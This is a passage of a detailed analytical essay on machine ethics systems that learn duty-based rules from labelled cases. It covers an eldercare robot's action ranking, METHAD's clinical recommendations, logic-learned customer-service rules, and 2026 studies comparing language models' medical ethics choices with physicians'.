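| Seek task | 2, 0, 0, -2, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |

Clause 8 alone would be enough to favour reminding. It favours an action that is at least one point better on honouring commitments, as long as it is no worse on harm or immobility, at most two points worse on good and at most three points worse on readiness. No clause favours any other action over reminding. The other five actions also fall into a single order: seek task, charge, engage, warn, notify.

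In EthEl, a reminder interfered with the patient's autonomy, so the harm or benefit at stake had to justify it. In this table, reminding does not reduce autonomy, harm is zero throughout, and reminding scores -1 for good because it keeps the robot from looking for other ways to help. The robot reminds the patient because it has a commitment to do so on the doctor's orders. That removes EthEl's difficulty with the comfort medicine, since the commitment holds however small the benefit is.

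Every clause in the principle sets a minimum difference of at least -1 for honouring commitments, so an action that is two points worse on that duty cannot be preferred. When a reminder is due, the other five actions are all two points worse than reminding. Suppose that the patient has also been motionless for too long, and that engaging scores +1 for preventing immobility and reminding scores -1, with the other levels as before. Engaging is still two points worse on commitments, and reminding is now two points worse on immobility, so neither satisfies any clause and the principle prefers neither. The same thing happens if the other action would prevent harm, however much.

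Unlike the driving principle, this one can leave a pair of actions where neither satisfies a clause, so the order of the list may again decide what the robot does. Most people would check on the motionless patient first. The decision tree may contain examples that assign different levels when a reminder and a possible emergency coincide, which would avoid the problem. But an ethicist would then have settled the conflict by choosing the levels, without using the learned clauses.

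### What happens when the patient refuses

The worked example in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* starts after the robot has delivered its reminder and the patient has refused the medicine. The robot's battery is full.

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
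| Harm | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Good | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| Non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Warning now ranks first, followed by notifying, seeking a task, charging, engaging and reminding. Warning and notifying both prevent harm, but clause 5 ranks warning higher because it interferes less with the patient's autonomy. Clause 7 ranks both above seeking a task because preventing harm matters more here than the good the robot might do elsewhere.

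The principle favours warning over notifying as long as the two actions differ only on autonomy, so the robot will move on to notifying only if the decision tree changes the levels after the patient ignores the warning. Lowering warning by one point on harm would be enough, since clause 7 would then favour notifying. The tree has already changed reminding from +1 to -1 on honouring commitments after the patient's refusal, which is part of why the robot does not simply remind the patient again.

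Much of this robot's moral judgment therefore depends on the tree. The clauses come from consensus cases, but the tree's examples come from the project ethicist alone. The patient does not set any of the levels either, a point that critics of expert-set values in eldercare discuss at length.

The tree also uses less information than EthEl did, since none of the ten perceptions records how harmful a missed dose would be or how many hours remain. The doctor's entries can influence when "medication reminder time" becomes true, but after a refusal the levels depend only on the perceptions. The table above therefore applies equally to a vitamin pill and a heart drug. EthEl could distinguish between them, though it had few other abilities.

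### Explaining the choice

A machine with an explicit principle should be able to justify its actions, but *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* says that the existing robot could not yet do so, because much of what determined its choices was implicit. The paper provides a method for justifying them that comes from formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a decision as a network of arguments, some of which attack others.

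For the patient who refused his medicine, the method builds two kinds of argument. One kind supports an action, such as warning, on the assumption that its consequences are acceptable. The other kind denies such an assumption. For example, if the consequences of warning are acceptable, and are preferable under clause 7 to those of charging, then the consequences of charging are not acceptable. This argument attacks the argument for charging.

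The example has ten arguments. Four support one action each (charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task), and the other six are attacks. Reminding and engaging get no argument because neither satisfies any duty in this situation. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack each other and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it is accepted, along with its three attacks on charging, notifying and seeking a task. The other arguments are rejected.

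A nurse who asked why the robot did not go and charge could then get a definite answer. Warning was two points better on preventing harm, and clause 7 requires an advantage of only one. Warning was one point worse on both autonomy and readiness, but clause 7 sets no limit on either. The two actions were equal on the remaining duties. If several actions tie for first place, the method finds a different acceptable set for each.

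Sometimes more than one clause supports the same preference. Warning also beats charging by clause 10, and it beats notifying by clause 3 as well as clause 5, although the paper lists just one clause for each comparison. The additional clauses don't change the choice, but they could matter to its justification, because different clauses may come from different training cases.

Leaving out actions that satisfy no duty is a more serious flaw. The paper reasons that such actions must be less preferable, but this is not true under its own principle. For example, one action might score 0 on every duty while another scores +1 on readiness, -1 on harm and 0 elsewhere. The harmless action satisfies clause 7 and the other satisfies no clause, so the principle prefers the harmless action. The explanation method would drop it and justify the harmful one. Neither published table contains an action that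 scores 0 on every duty, but a robot that could stay where it is might well have one.

The paper also applies argumentation to contradictory perceptions. Suppose the sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and faulty. Under the paper's two rules, a low battery is not fully charged, and a fully charged battery is not low unless it is faulty. The second rule doesn't apply because of the fault, so the system keeps "low" and removes "fully charged". The decision tree then produces new levels from the corrected list of perceptions.

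Charging now scores 2 on readiness, and reminding and engaging drop to -2. Warning still comes first, which seems right for a patient who is refusing medicine. Charging and seeking a task used to have a clear order but now tie, although the paper treats the comparisons among the actions as unchanged. Charging is now three points better on readiness than seeking a task and two points worse on good, which just satisfies clause 9, while seeking a task still satisfies clause 4. They tie because seeking a task kept its old readiness level of -1 when reminding and engaging dropped to -2. If it had dropped too, charging would have ranked above seeking a task.

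No one has tested the method with the people who would hear the explanations. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and worked examples, and leaves explanation through dialogue to future work. The account above would satisfy an engineer, but a patient who wants to know why a robot is about to contact his doctor would need it worded differently.

### From chosen actions to real care

The demonstrations showed that a robot can choose its next action by sorting its options with a learned principle, and then carry it out. Dennis and Fisher describe a version that ran on top of a Nao simulator and that the team evaluated in scenarios with the six actions. Anderson and colleagues report implementing the paradigm in both a simulated and a real robot. These demonstrations of a decision procedure were not trials with patients, so they give no evidence about whether elderly people would take more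 of their medicine, welcome the robot's visits or feel respected by it.

The Ethical Turing Test doesn't fill this gap, because its questions state facts that a robot in a patient's room would have to establish for itself. When a patient says "not now" in the middle of a conversation, the robot has to classify the answer as a refusal or a postponement, and that determines which of the two tables above applies. If it sets the perception "refused medication" to true, it warns the patient that it will contact an overseer. If it misheard him, the outcome is wrong even though the principle worked as designed.

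Dennis and Fisher found this weakness in all the ethical reasoning systems they surveyed. The case studies either gathered evidence in very simple ways or relied on an outside source to supply the information in a suitable form. They also point out that different duties need different kinds of evidence. Readiness is mostly a matter of battery charge, which a robot can measure, but "good" is far more abstract. Some robots simulate what will happen next to predict whether a person will get hurt, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation could establish a risk to someone's autonomy.

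Speed is a smaller problem for this robot than for most. Dennis and Fisher note that ethical reasoning often has to happen in real time and that most systems have compromised on this. The robot's six actions make only 15 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly, and a patient who has refused a tablet does not need a split-second answer. The robot will probably take longer to work out what he meant than to sort the actions.

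Their remaining concern is verification. They observe that even in this fairly simple case study, the 13 regions leave room for two kinds of error. Programmers may implement the rules wrongly, or the rules may fail to express people's values. The limit on commitments is an example of the second kind, since a program could apply clause 8 perfectly and still not rank attending to a motionless patient above giving a reminder.

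Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture in which a separate component for each ethical feature gathers evidence and passes it to an arbiter that applies the rules, so that engineers can verify the rules separately from the sensing. In the value-driven robot, one decision tree supplies the levels for all seven duties. Their design would divide that tree's work among seven components that could each be tested separately, but they had not built it when they published the proposal in 2018.

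## Later systems that learned from labelled ethical cases

MedEthEx's closest successor is METHAD, a program that advises hospital staff on ethical dilemmas. A team at the Technical University of Munich described it in the American Journal of Bioethics in 2022. MedEthEx dealt only with patients who refuse treatment, whereas METHAD also covers abortion, consent from minors, advance directives, futile treatment and decisions to stop treatment. On the project's web page, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues explain that they chose Beauchamp and Childress's principles because the same factors recur in every type of case and are easy to express as numbers. They left out justice, as the MedEthEx team had, because theories of justice differ on how to share out health care.

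The METHAD team considered inductive logic programming but rejected it, arguing that logical rules deal only in true and false and that a rule list covering every relevant factor would be long and convoluted. The first objection doesn't fit MedEthEx well, since its clauses work on graded levels. The second is more serious, because METHAD uses 20 features of a case, while MedEthEx used three duties.

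### How METHAD turns a case into a recommendation

For benefit, the user answers questions about how much the treatment would lengthen or improve the patient's life and how likely that is. For harm, the questions cover how serious and how likely its risks and side effects are. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide on four grades, from "not capable" to "fully capable", and describes any advance directive or relative who can speak for the patient.

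METHAD therefore counts only harm caused by the treatment, not harm the untreated illness would cause. Its cases can set harm against benefit, which MedEthEx's could not. In one published example, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects, although the child's prognosis is very good. METHAD recommends continuing the treatment.

It makes its recommendations using a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named nodes joined by weighted connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, others stand for principles such as autonomy, and one holds the recommendation. At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. An S-shaped function converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values stop changing.

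A toy map with invented weights shows the process. Its four nodes are life gained by treatment, capacity to decide, autonomy and the recommendation. Life gained pushes the recommendation up with a weight of 3. Capacity raises autonomy with a weight of 4. Autonomy pushes the recommendation down with a weight of 5, because this patient is refusing treatment. Life gained and capacity stay at 1, autonomy and the recommendation start at 0, and the squeezing function is f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

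| Step | Autonomy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | f(4) = 0.98 | f(3 - 0) = 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.98 | f(3 - 4.91) = 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The recommendation jumps to 0.95 and then drops to 0.13, because capacity acts on it only through autonomy, which takes an extra step. In a published example of a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment, METHAD's output also spikes and then settles against intervening. If the toy patient had no capacity, the recommendation would settle at 0.62.

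METHAD's real map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. The ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and which to connect, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose recommendations come closest to the labels, combines them into new sets and occasionally changes a weight at random. A final value of 0.5 or more counts as a recommendation to treat.

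### Sixty-nine cases from the casebooks

The team considered three sources of labels. They rejected court judgments, which depend partly on matters irrelevant to ethics, and public surveys, which could not convey the detail of a clinical case. They chose the kind of cases that go to clinical ethics committees, and took them from seven published casebooks rather than their own hospital to reduce regional bias.

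The casebooks often suggested a solution, and where they did not, the institute's ethics team specified what a committee would most likely decide. Some of METHAD's labels are therefore predictions of committee decisions rather than ethicists' own verdicts. The team also added copies of the original cases with a single value changed, so that the algorithm could learn which factor affected the decision.

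To test the map on cases it had not learned from, the team split the 69 cases three times, each time training on 46 and testing on the other 23. They trained ten maps on each split and averaged the results.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
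| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The 75 per cent test accuracy is the important figure, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many labels favoured treatment, since always giving the more common answer might also do well. It could also be too high if an original case and its variation fell on opposite sides of a split, because the map would then have been tested on a case very similar to one it had trained on. The fall from 92 to 75 per cent is unsurprising for a map with more weights than training cases.

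METHAD did best on refusals, but only after the team corrected a fault. At first, it recommended treating fully competent patients against their will, with outputs 0.3 to 0.6 above the labels. In many training cases, a large gain in life and negligible side effects went with treating, and the map had not learned that autonomy can override this. The team added variations in which autonomy is decisive, and these probably contributed to the 92 per cent result.

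MedEthEx learned the same lesson from a single case, in which a patient refused an antibiotic, because a clause can set a minimum for autonomy and ignore the other duties. METHAD adds up weighted influences, so its autonomy weights must be large enough to outweigh the greatest possible benefit, and the algorithm learns weights that large only if the training cases require them.

### The commentaries on METHAD

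The METHAD project's page lists 26 sets of commentators. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, found 44 publications on the subject. Most of them refer to METHAD or to the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed tool for estimating what an incapacitated patient would want. Only one of the publications was based on empirical research.

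Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, liked that METHAD makes its weights visible. A committee that disagrees with the program's advice can see how much weight it gave to autonomy and to benefit, and then has to explain why the committee would weigh them differently.

The commentators doubted that METHAD could improve on the committees it learned from. A program that reads lung scans can outperform radiologists because its training includes cancers that radiologists missed and later tests confirmed. No later test can confirm an ethical verdict, so a program trained on committees' verdicts can at best match the committees. The team said it aimed only to replicate committee recommendations, so it did not overclaim, but the limit still applies. The commentators acknowledge that a program that only matched a committee would still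 help on a night when no committee can meet.

Their other objection is that METHAD's training cases are rather obvious, and the trade-offs that settle them may not apply to hard cases. A committee can easily agree that an unconscious adult should have painful emergency surgery that will very probably save his life. It is harder to agree on whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. MedEthEx and GenEth have the same weakness by design, because the Andersons trained them only on cases where ethicists agree.

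Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argued that METHAD leans towards treatment. One of their reasons is that the output has no neutral midpoint. The lack of an exact midpoint matters little, because a continuous output will almost never be exactly 0.5, but a band around 0.5 in which the program gave no advice would be an improvement. Their stronger reason is that METHAD evaluates outcomes twice, as benefit and as harm, and leaves out fairness. The early errors on competent refusals did lean towards treatment, which is consistent with their argument.

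They also warned that different users would enter different values for the same patient. This applies equally to MedEthEx.

Coin and Dubljević prefer a model that rates the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, and at first they would let machines act only when all three ratings agree. This rule is cautious, but a machine that followed it would never have to settle a conflict between duties.

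In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) argue that any such algorithm is unethical if it ignores justice, as METHAD does. This seems too harsh for a prototype that leaves questions of cost to its user, though they are right that unequal access to care affects decisions about individual patients. They offer as a better model a system they helped develop, which checks researchers' requests for genetic data against the terms of the participants' consent and gives every applicant the same review. But that system works because the terms have already been agreed, whereas METHAD's users want advice because no agreed rule ranks the principles.

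The METHAD team replied to the commentaries the same year in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* The paper's abstract on PhilArchive divides them into concrete criticism of how the team developed METHAD and the general question of whether anyone should use such systems.

### Rules for customer service

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi also used ILP, but applied it to customer service instead of hospitals. Company codes of ethics require staff to be honest, accurate and discreet, but do not specify what an employee should say to a particular customer. The researchers wanted a program to learn the missing detailed rules from labelled conversations.

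They combined ILP with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a conclusion follows if some conditions hold and others can safely be assumed false. For example, under the rule "give the customer the information unless it is confidential", the program treats information as not confidential until it has evidence otherwise. This suits duties that apply unless something overrides them. The clauses in the Andersons' systems achieve a similar effect without an "unless", by setting minimums on several duties at once.

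In the main example of Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi's *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, a customer asks about a product, and the employee praises it as environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. The learner received this answer and two others labelled unethical, plus two labelled acceptable. It drafted a rule from the facts about each unethical answer, replaced the particular answer with a variable and looked for the shortest version that still fitted the examples. The result was:

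- An answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is not relevant to what the customer asked.

The rule is sensible and easy to read, but the five examples support only part of it. Every unethical answer used a sensitive slogan and was irrelevant, while no acceptable answer had either feature. "An answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan" fits the examples just as well and is shorter, so a learner that prefers short rules should have chosen it. That shorter rule would forbid telling a customer who asks about pollution that the product is environmentally friendly. A single example of such an answer labelled acceptable would have justified the irrelevance condition, but the published examples include none.

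Two further scenarios produced two more rules. It is unethical to give one client information about another without authorisation, and it is unethical to give a customer bad information about a competitor. The second rule comes from a scenario in which an employee truthfully tells a customer that a rival firm uses substandard materials. The duties conflict because candour favours telling her and professional courtesy favours silence. The learned rule leaves out candour, so it would also forbid warning her that the rival's product is dangerous. An "unless" condition could fix this, but the learner would need a case that calls for one.

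The Andersons' clauses compare two actions and show what each gains and loses on every duty. The main difference in Dyoub and colleagues' approach is that it classifies one answer at a time as unethical or not, so a label can settle a conflict between duties without the rule showing that there was one. They chose this partly because they doubted that anyone can measure duties on a scale from -2 to +2.

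Their first learner had to reprocess every example whenever a new one arrived, and it slowed down badly as the examples multiplied. In Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi's *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), which applies the method to chatbots, they switched to a learner that revises its rule one case at a time. A human trainer types in requests and responses and labels each response. The published example begins like this:

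| Response | Trainer's label | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| Makes a claim with supporting evidence | Acceptable | Unethical if it lacks supporting evidence |
| Tells the customer that without the product she will become fat | Unethical | Unchanged |
| Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Acceptable | Unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |

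Like GenEth, the learner starts with a rule that covers everything and narrows it when a counterexample appears. The fourth label is odd because the researchers say that manipulating customers by deliberately evoking fear or sadness is unethical. They also say that appealing to emotions is an effective way to reach customers, and the single feature "exploits emotions" cannot distinguish such appeals from manipulation. GenEth's test for contradictions would reveal the missing feature if the trainer also labelled a manipulative but truthful answer unethical.

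Dyoub and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples. They reported no test on cases held out from training and left trials in real chats for future work.

### Reading priorities off many choices

Two studies from 2026 instead present many dilemmas to people or language models and examine which values their choices favour.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas and had two physicians review each one. Each dilemma offers a choice between medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values from Beauchamp and Childress's set of four. The method uses the choices a person or model makes to estimate the relative priority they give each value. The researchers applied it to a panel of US physicians and to leading language models.

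Both the physicians and the models had distinct priorities. The models often acknowledged values on both sides of a dilemma, yet made highly consistent decisions when asked repeatedly, even on cases that sharply divided the physicians. By the Andersons' standard, a machine should not decide such cases.

People can inspect the estimated priorities, but these are not a rule for resolving conflicts. In MedEthEx, for example, whether autonomy outweighs great benefit depends on whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and a single number for the priority of autonomy would not show that condition.

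The same problem affects *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas (2026)*, which measured how often each of the four principles prevailed in the choices of 11 language models. Autonomy consistently prevailed over beneficence when the two conflicted. When beneficence conflicted with nonmaleficence, some models put the patient's welfare first and others the avoidance of harm. Justice prevailed most often in every model, usually as equal shares and less often as priority for those in greater need. MedEthEx and METHAD both left out justice, so neither could have shown such a preference.

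Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, looked at verdicts instead of values. They wrote 60 short dilemmas, 20 about clinical practice and the rest about technology, research and public health. Five models from 2025 or earlier (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B) answered each question yes or no three times.

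Pairs of models gave the same answer in 79 per cent of comparisons. The study also reports a kappa of 0.55, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Llama-3-8B endorsed the proposed action only 17 per cent of the time, against 39 to 44 per cent for the others. When asked three times, individual models gave the same answer each time in 85 to 100 per cent of the dilemmas.

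In the Ethical Turing Test, the four outside ethicists agreed with each other in 77 per cent of comparisons. The near match may be a coincidence, since the questions were different, but it suggests that consensus is no easier to reach with a panel of models than with a panel of ethicists. Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers and do not say which model was right. Each model had to give a reason, but only after its answer. The reason may not describe what produced the answer, and it does not commit the model to anything in the next case.

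### Comparing the systems

| System or study | Labelled cases | Source of the labels | Check on new or outside judgments | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | 4 | A book by Buchanan and Brock, and the project ethicist | None by outside ethicists | 4 clauses |
| GenEth | 17 in four domains | Project ethicist | Five ethicists on 28 dilemmas, 11 of them new | Clauses for each domain |
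| METHAD | 69 | Casebooks and the institute's ethics team | 75% agreement on held-out cases | A map with 54 weights |
| Dyoub and colleagues, slogans | 5 | The system's user | None | One rule with two conditions |
| Chandak and colleagues | 50 | Choices by physicians and models | Models compared with physicians | Estimated priorities |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | 60 | No correct answers, only models' choices | Models compared with each other | Answers and stated reasons |

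METHAD is the only system here with a separate score for cases it had not learned from, which was 75 per cent. Outside ethicists agreed with GenEth on somewhere between 61 and 100 per cent of the new dilemmas, a range that includes METHAD's score. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the ethicists could object to GenEth's answers, whereas METHAD's answers were checked against labels from the same sources as its training cases.

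Every node in METHAD's map has a name, so an ethicist can check that capacity strengthens autonomy and that side effects count against treatment. It is harder to predict what the map will do with a competent refusal, because the result depends on many weights acting over several steps. The team discovered the fault by running the program. In MedEthEx, a reader can find out what happens to a competent refusal by reading the first clause.

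The difference in readability comes from both the kind of learner and the number of cases, and how much each contributes can be tested. The METHAD team argued against inductive logic programming but did not report trying it. Running it on their 69 cases, with the same 20 questions and three splits, would show whether the rules become as long and convoluted as the team feared, and whether they agree with more than 75 per cent of the held-out labels.

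## How much a few labelled cases can establish

MedEthEx learned its rule from four labelled cases, and GenEth learned its driving principle from six. The principle MedEthEx learned from those four cases also covered the other 14, and Anderson and colleagues took this as support for their method. Dyoub and colleagues argue that ethical examples are scarce, and that inductive logic programming can manage with few because its background knowledge narrows the choice of rules in advance. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) contrast early programs, which relied on a few cases that people analysed by hand, with recent datasets, one of which holds 32,000 real-life situations.

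The dilemma that MedEthEx deals with has only 18 possible cases, so it is possible to count what four verdicts establish.

### What the four verdicts settle

By dominance, a verdict on one case also holds for any case that favours the chosen action at least as much on every duty. Readers can apply this rule to the four labels by hand, without a learning program. The table lists the differentials in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, and a "doubtful" refusal is one that is not fully autonomous.

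| Labelled case | Verdict | Differentials | Further cases that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | -4, -4, +3 | The other 8 fully autonomous refusals |
| Rumour | Accept | 0, -2, +2 | 1 doubtful refusal with nothing at stake |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | +2, +2, -2 | 3 doubtful refusals with more harm, more benefit or both at stake |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0, +4, -2 | None beyond those above |

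The four labelled cases and the 12 that follow from them make up 16 of the 18. In the other two, the refusal is doubtful and the treatment would prevent harm without adding any benefit. Their differentials for trying again are +2, 0, -2 and +4, 0, -2. An example of the first would be a patient who believes a false rumour and refuses an injection that would spare him a bad fortnight and change nothing else. The chemotherapy verdict doesn't settle his case, because the cancer patient also stood to lose some benefit, and that loss might have decided the verdict.

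MedEthEx's answer in both cases is to try again, because clause 3 does not depend on benefit. This answer is easy to accept when the harm is severe. It also follows from the chemotherapy verdict if a point of harm counts for at least as much as a point of benefit, which is roughly how Ross ranked the two duties. Only the case of the patient with the bad fortnight then remains in doubt.

We can also measure the program's contribution by counting the rules it had to choose between. With two possible verdicts on each of 18 cases, there are 262,144 possible sets of verdicts. The four labels alone leave 16,384 of them. Adding dominance leaves the program three to choose from: try again in both open cases, accept in both, or try again only when the harm is severe.

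Four labels can therefore support 16 verdicts, and four is not necessarily too few. They can do this because the levels are ordered, and the team supplied that order when it defined what +2 and -2 meant. The learning added little to it. Dyoub and colleagues are right that background knowledge makes small samples workable, but the only background knowledge that matters in MedEthEx is the assumption that doing better on a duty never counts against an action.

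### Chosen cases and random ones

There are 3,060 ways to pick four cases out of 18. If the team had drawn its four at random and applied dominance, it would have settled between nine and ten cases on average. Only 46 of the 3,060 sets settle 16 or more cases.

Only one set of four cases determines the verdicts on all 18: the antibiotic, the rumour, the facial growth, and the case of mild harm with no benefit. No other case implies the verdict on any of these, so an ethicist has to judge each one. The team used the first three, with chemotherapy as the fourth. Four cases drawn at random would include at least three from the set that determines all 18 less than 2 per cent of the time, which suggests that whoever chose the cases already had a good idea of where the verdict changes.

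Learning theorists call a set of examples a teaching set if someone who knows the answer chose them so that only one rule fits. Suppose a pupil knows that the law sets a minimum driving age but not what it is. A teacher can convey it with two examples, a 17-year-old who may drive and a 16-year-old who may not. A pupil who questioned strangers at random might need to ask dozens before finding both. Two examples are enough only because the pupil already knows that the rule is a single cut-off. In MedEthEx, dominance similarly limits which rules are possible.

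The usual worry about sample size therefore only partly applies. A teaching set can identify a rule from very few examples, provided that the rule is of the expected kind. Estimating how often the rule will be wrong on new cases takes many random ones, so a teaching set gives no error rate. METHAD's 75 per cent on held-out cases is a rough estimate of that sort, and MedEthEx's four cases don't provide one.

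Someone also has to choose the training cases. An ethicist can be sure about particular patients without being able to state the rule behind those judgments, so writing the rule down is useful. But whoever chose the antibiotic patient, the most extreme fully autonomous refusal possible, already understood most of clause 1 before the program ran.

The driving cases were less efficient, since case 4 adds no information beyond case 6. Taking control has the differentials 0, 0, -2, 0, 2 in case 6 (the pedestrian) and 1, 0, -2, 0, 4 in case 4 (the hay bale). Case 4 favours taking control at least as much on every duty, so its verdict follows from that of case 6.

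More labelled cases wouldn't necessarily establish more. Zhong and colleagues describe the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected more than 40 million decisions about unavoidable accidents involving driverless cars. Its scenarios varied nine factors, such as whether the people at risk were young or old. The responses provide a great deal of evidence about how people answer those questions, but none about a car that drifts across an empty road. Zhong and colleagues also report a criticism of Delphi, a neural network that its developers trained on a very large body of moral judgments. The critics asked what would count as a representative sample of situations, which is as hard to answer for a large dataset as for a small one.

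### Where no verdict reaches

Where the labels and dominance don't settle a case, the answer depends on how the program generalizes. It extends each clause until it meets a negative case, and it restricts as few duties as possible. A more cautious program could have fitted the four labels just as well by using each training case's own differentials as the minimums and giving no answer elsewhere.

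Neither habit is evidence about medicine. There are good reasons to prefer short rules, and a rule that mentions fewer duties is shorter, but no ethicist said that benefit stops mattering once some harm is at stake.

This hardly matters within the 18 cases. But the team drew its principle over all 729 combinations of differentials that three duties allow, and the Andersons later reused it in EthEl, where levels change by the hour. The table shows the results over the full range for MedEthEx and the driving principle.

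| | MedEthEx | Driving principle |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | 4 | 6 |
| Duties | 3 | 5 |
| Combinations of differentials | 729 | 18,225 |
| Settled by dominance | 482 (66%) | 3,290 (18%) |
| Settled only by the program's extensions | 96 (13%) | 1,940 (11%) |
| Each action satisfies a clause against the other | 151 (21%) | 12,995 (71%) |

In cases that dominance doesn't decide, the extended clauses of both principles produce more ties than answers. The percentages show how much of each principle depends on ethicists' verdicts, but they don't predict how often either would fail in practice.

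One of MedEthEx's 151 ties has differentials of +1 for avoiding harm, -4 for benefit and -2 for autonomy. Suppose a doctor can either press a patient to have a treatment he doesn't want or give him one he does want. The unwanted treatment is slightly safer, but the wanted one would improve his life enormously. Clause 3 favours the unwanted treatment because it is one point better on harm and no more than two points worse on autonomy. Clauses 2 and 4 favour the wanted one. The principle therefore prefers each treatment to the other, though hardly any doctor would hesitate to give the wanted one. Clause 3 is at fault because it ignores the benefit.

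The order of search can also affect the learned principle. It makes no difference in MedEthEx, because each of the four cases has only one set of loosest minimums that excludes the negative cases. It does matter in the driving example, where the program gave the hay bale case a collision clause, although a harm clause would have worked as well. If the ethicist had entered the pedestrian case first, only a minimum on harm would have worked. That minimum would also have covered the hay bale case, so the principle would never have acquired its collision clause.

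That accident can change what the car does. Suppose braking hard would save a car from scraping a trailer but injure a passenger who isn't wearing a seat belt, while braking gently would scrape the trailer and hurt nobody. Say the two actions differ by one point on collisions and two on harm, and are equal otherwise. Under the published principle, hard braking satisfies the collision clause and gentle braking satisfies the harm clause, so they tie. Without the collision clause, the car brakes gently. The ethicists' verdicts don't show which principle is better, because both match the verdicts in all six cases.

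### The judgments that come before the rule

This counting takes the levels as given, but someone has to assign them. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, the Andersons' first program based on Ross's duties, called W.D. after him, required the user to say how far each possible action satisfied or violated each duty. MedEthEx asks the doctor questions instead, but she still has to judge the answers.

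She has made most of the moral judgments by the time she has answered, because the verdict depends on how she has classed the refusal, the harm and the benefit. The distinction between some harm and severe harm looks like the most serious on the scale, but it never changes a verdict in the 18 cases. The distinctions between some harm and none, and between harm and benefit, often do.

The case of the man with the virus shows how much depends on where those lines fall. The medicine would have relieved some of his symptoms, and the team coded this relief as a benefit. Someone else might count fever and aches as a harm and code the relief as preventing some of it. The differentials for accepting his refusal would then be -2, 0, +2 instead of 0, -2, +2. Those are the values for mild harm with no benefit, one of the two cases the labels don't settle. The ethicists' verdict in that case would now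 be to accept the refusal, so the program would have learned the opposite of what MedEthEx advises there.

A third coder might count the relief both ways, as the team did with the cancer patient's extra months. The virus patient and the cancer patient would then have identical levels and opposite verdicts, and no principle could fit both. So three ethicists who agree completely about what to do for these two patients could produce a rule, a contrary rule or a contradiction, depending on how each codes symptom relief. GenEth would report the contradiction, but it cannot detect that a consistent coding is questionable.

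The team's definitions limit this freedom, and a doctor who uses the interface repeatedly will probably apply them in much the same way each time. But the people who wrote the definitions wanted the verdicts to come out right, so agreement between the coded cases and the rule is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhong and colleagues say that computing ethics without simplifying assumptions or subjective interpretation is difficult, a problem that researchers identified in 2006 and still haven't solved.

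### Narrow domains and provisional rules

Critics object to the scope of this work as well as its sample size. The sharpest objection comes from the philosopher Alejandro Rosas in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, a joint paper by machine ethicists to which the Andersons also contributed. He argues that a robot in a limited domain, such as health care, doesn't need to reason about ethics, because its programmers can work out what it should do for each set of facts and program it accordingly, much as a bank's programmers make a cash machine honest.

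MedEthEx is vulnerable to this. An ethicist could label all 18 cases in an afternoon, and a program that looked up those labels would be right as often as the ethicist was. The learned clauses aren't needed to get the answers, though they are easier to read and justify than a list.

Rosas's argument weakens as the number of duties grows. The eldercare robot's seven duties allow almost 4.8 million combinations of differentials if each level runs from -2 to +2. Nobody could label all of those one by one, so a robot with that many duties needs a general rule. But a few labelled cases settle a smaller share of a larger space, as the fall from 66 per cent to 18 per cent in the table suggests. The Andersons' method was therefore most reliable with few duties, when a list would have worked just as well.

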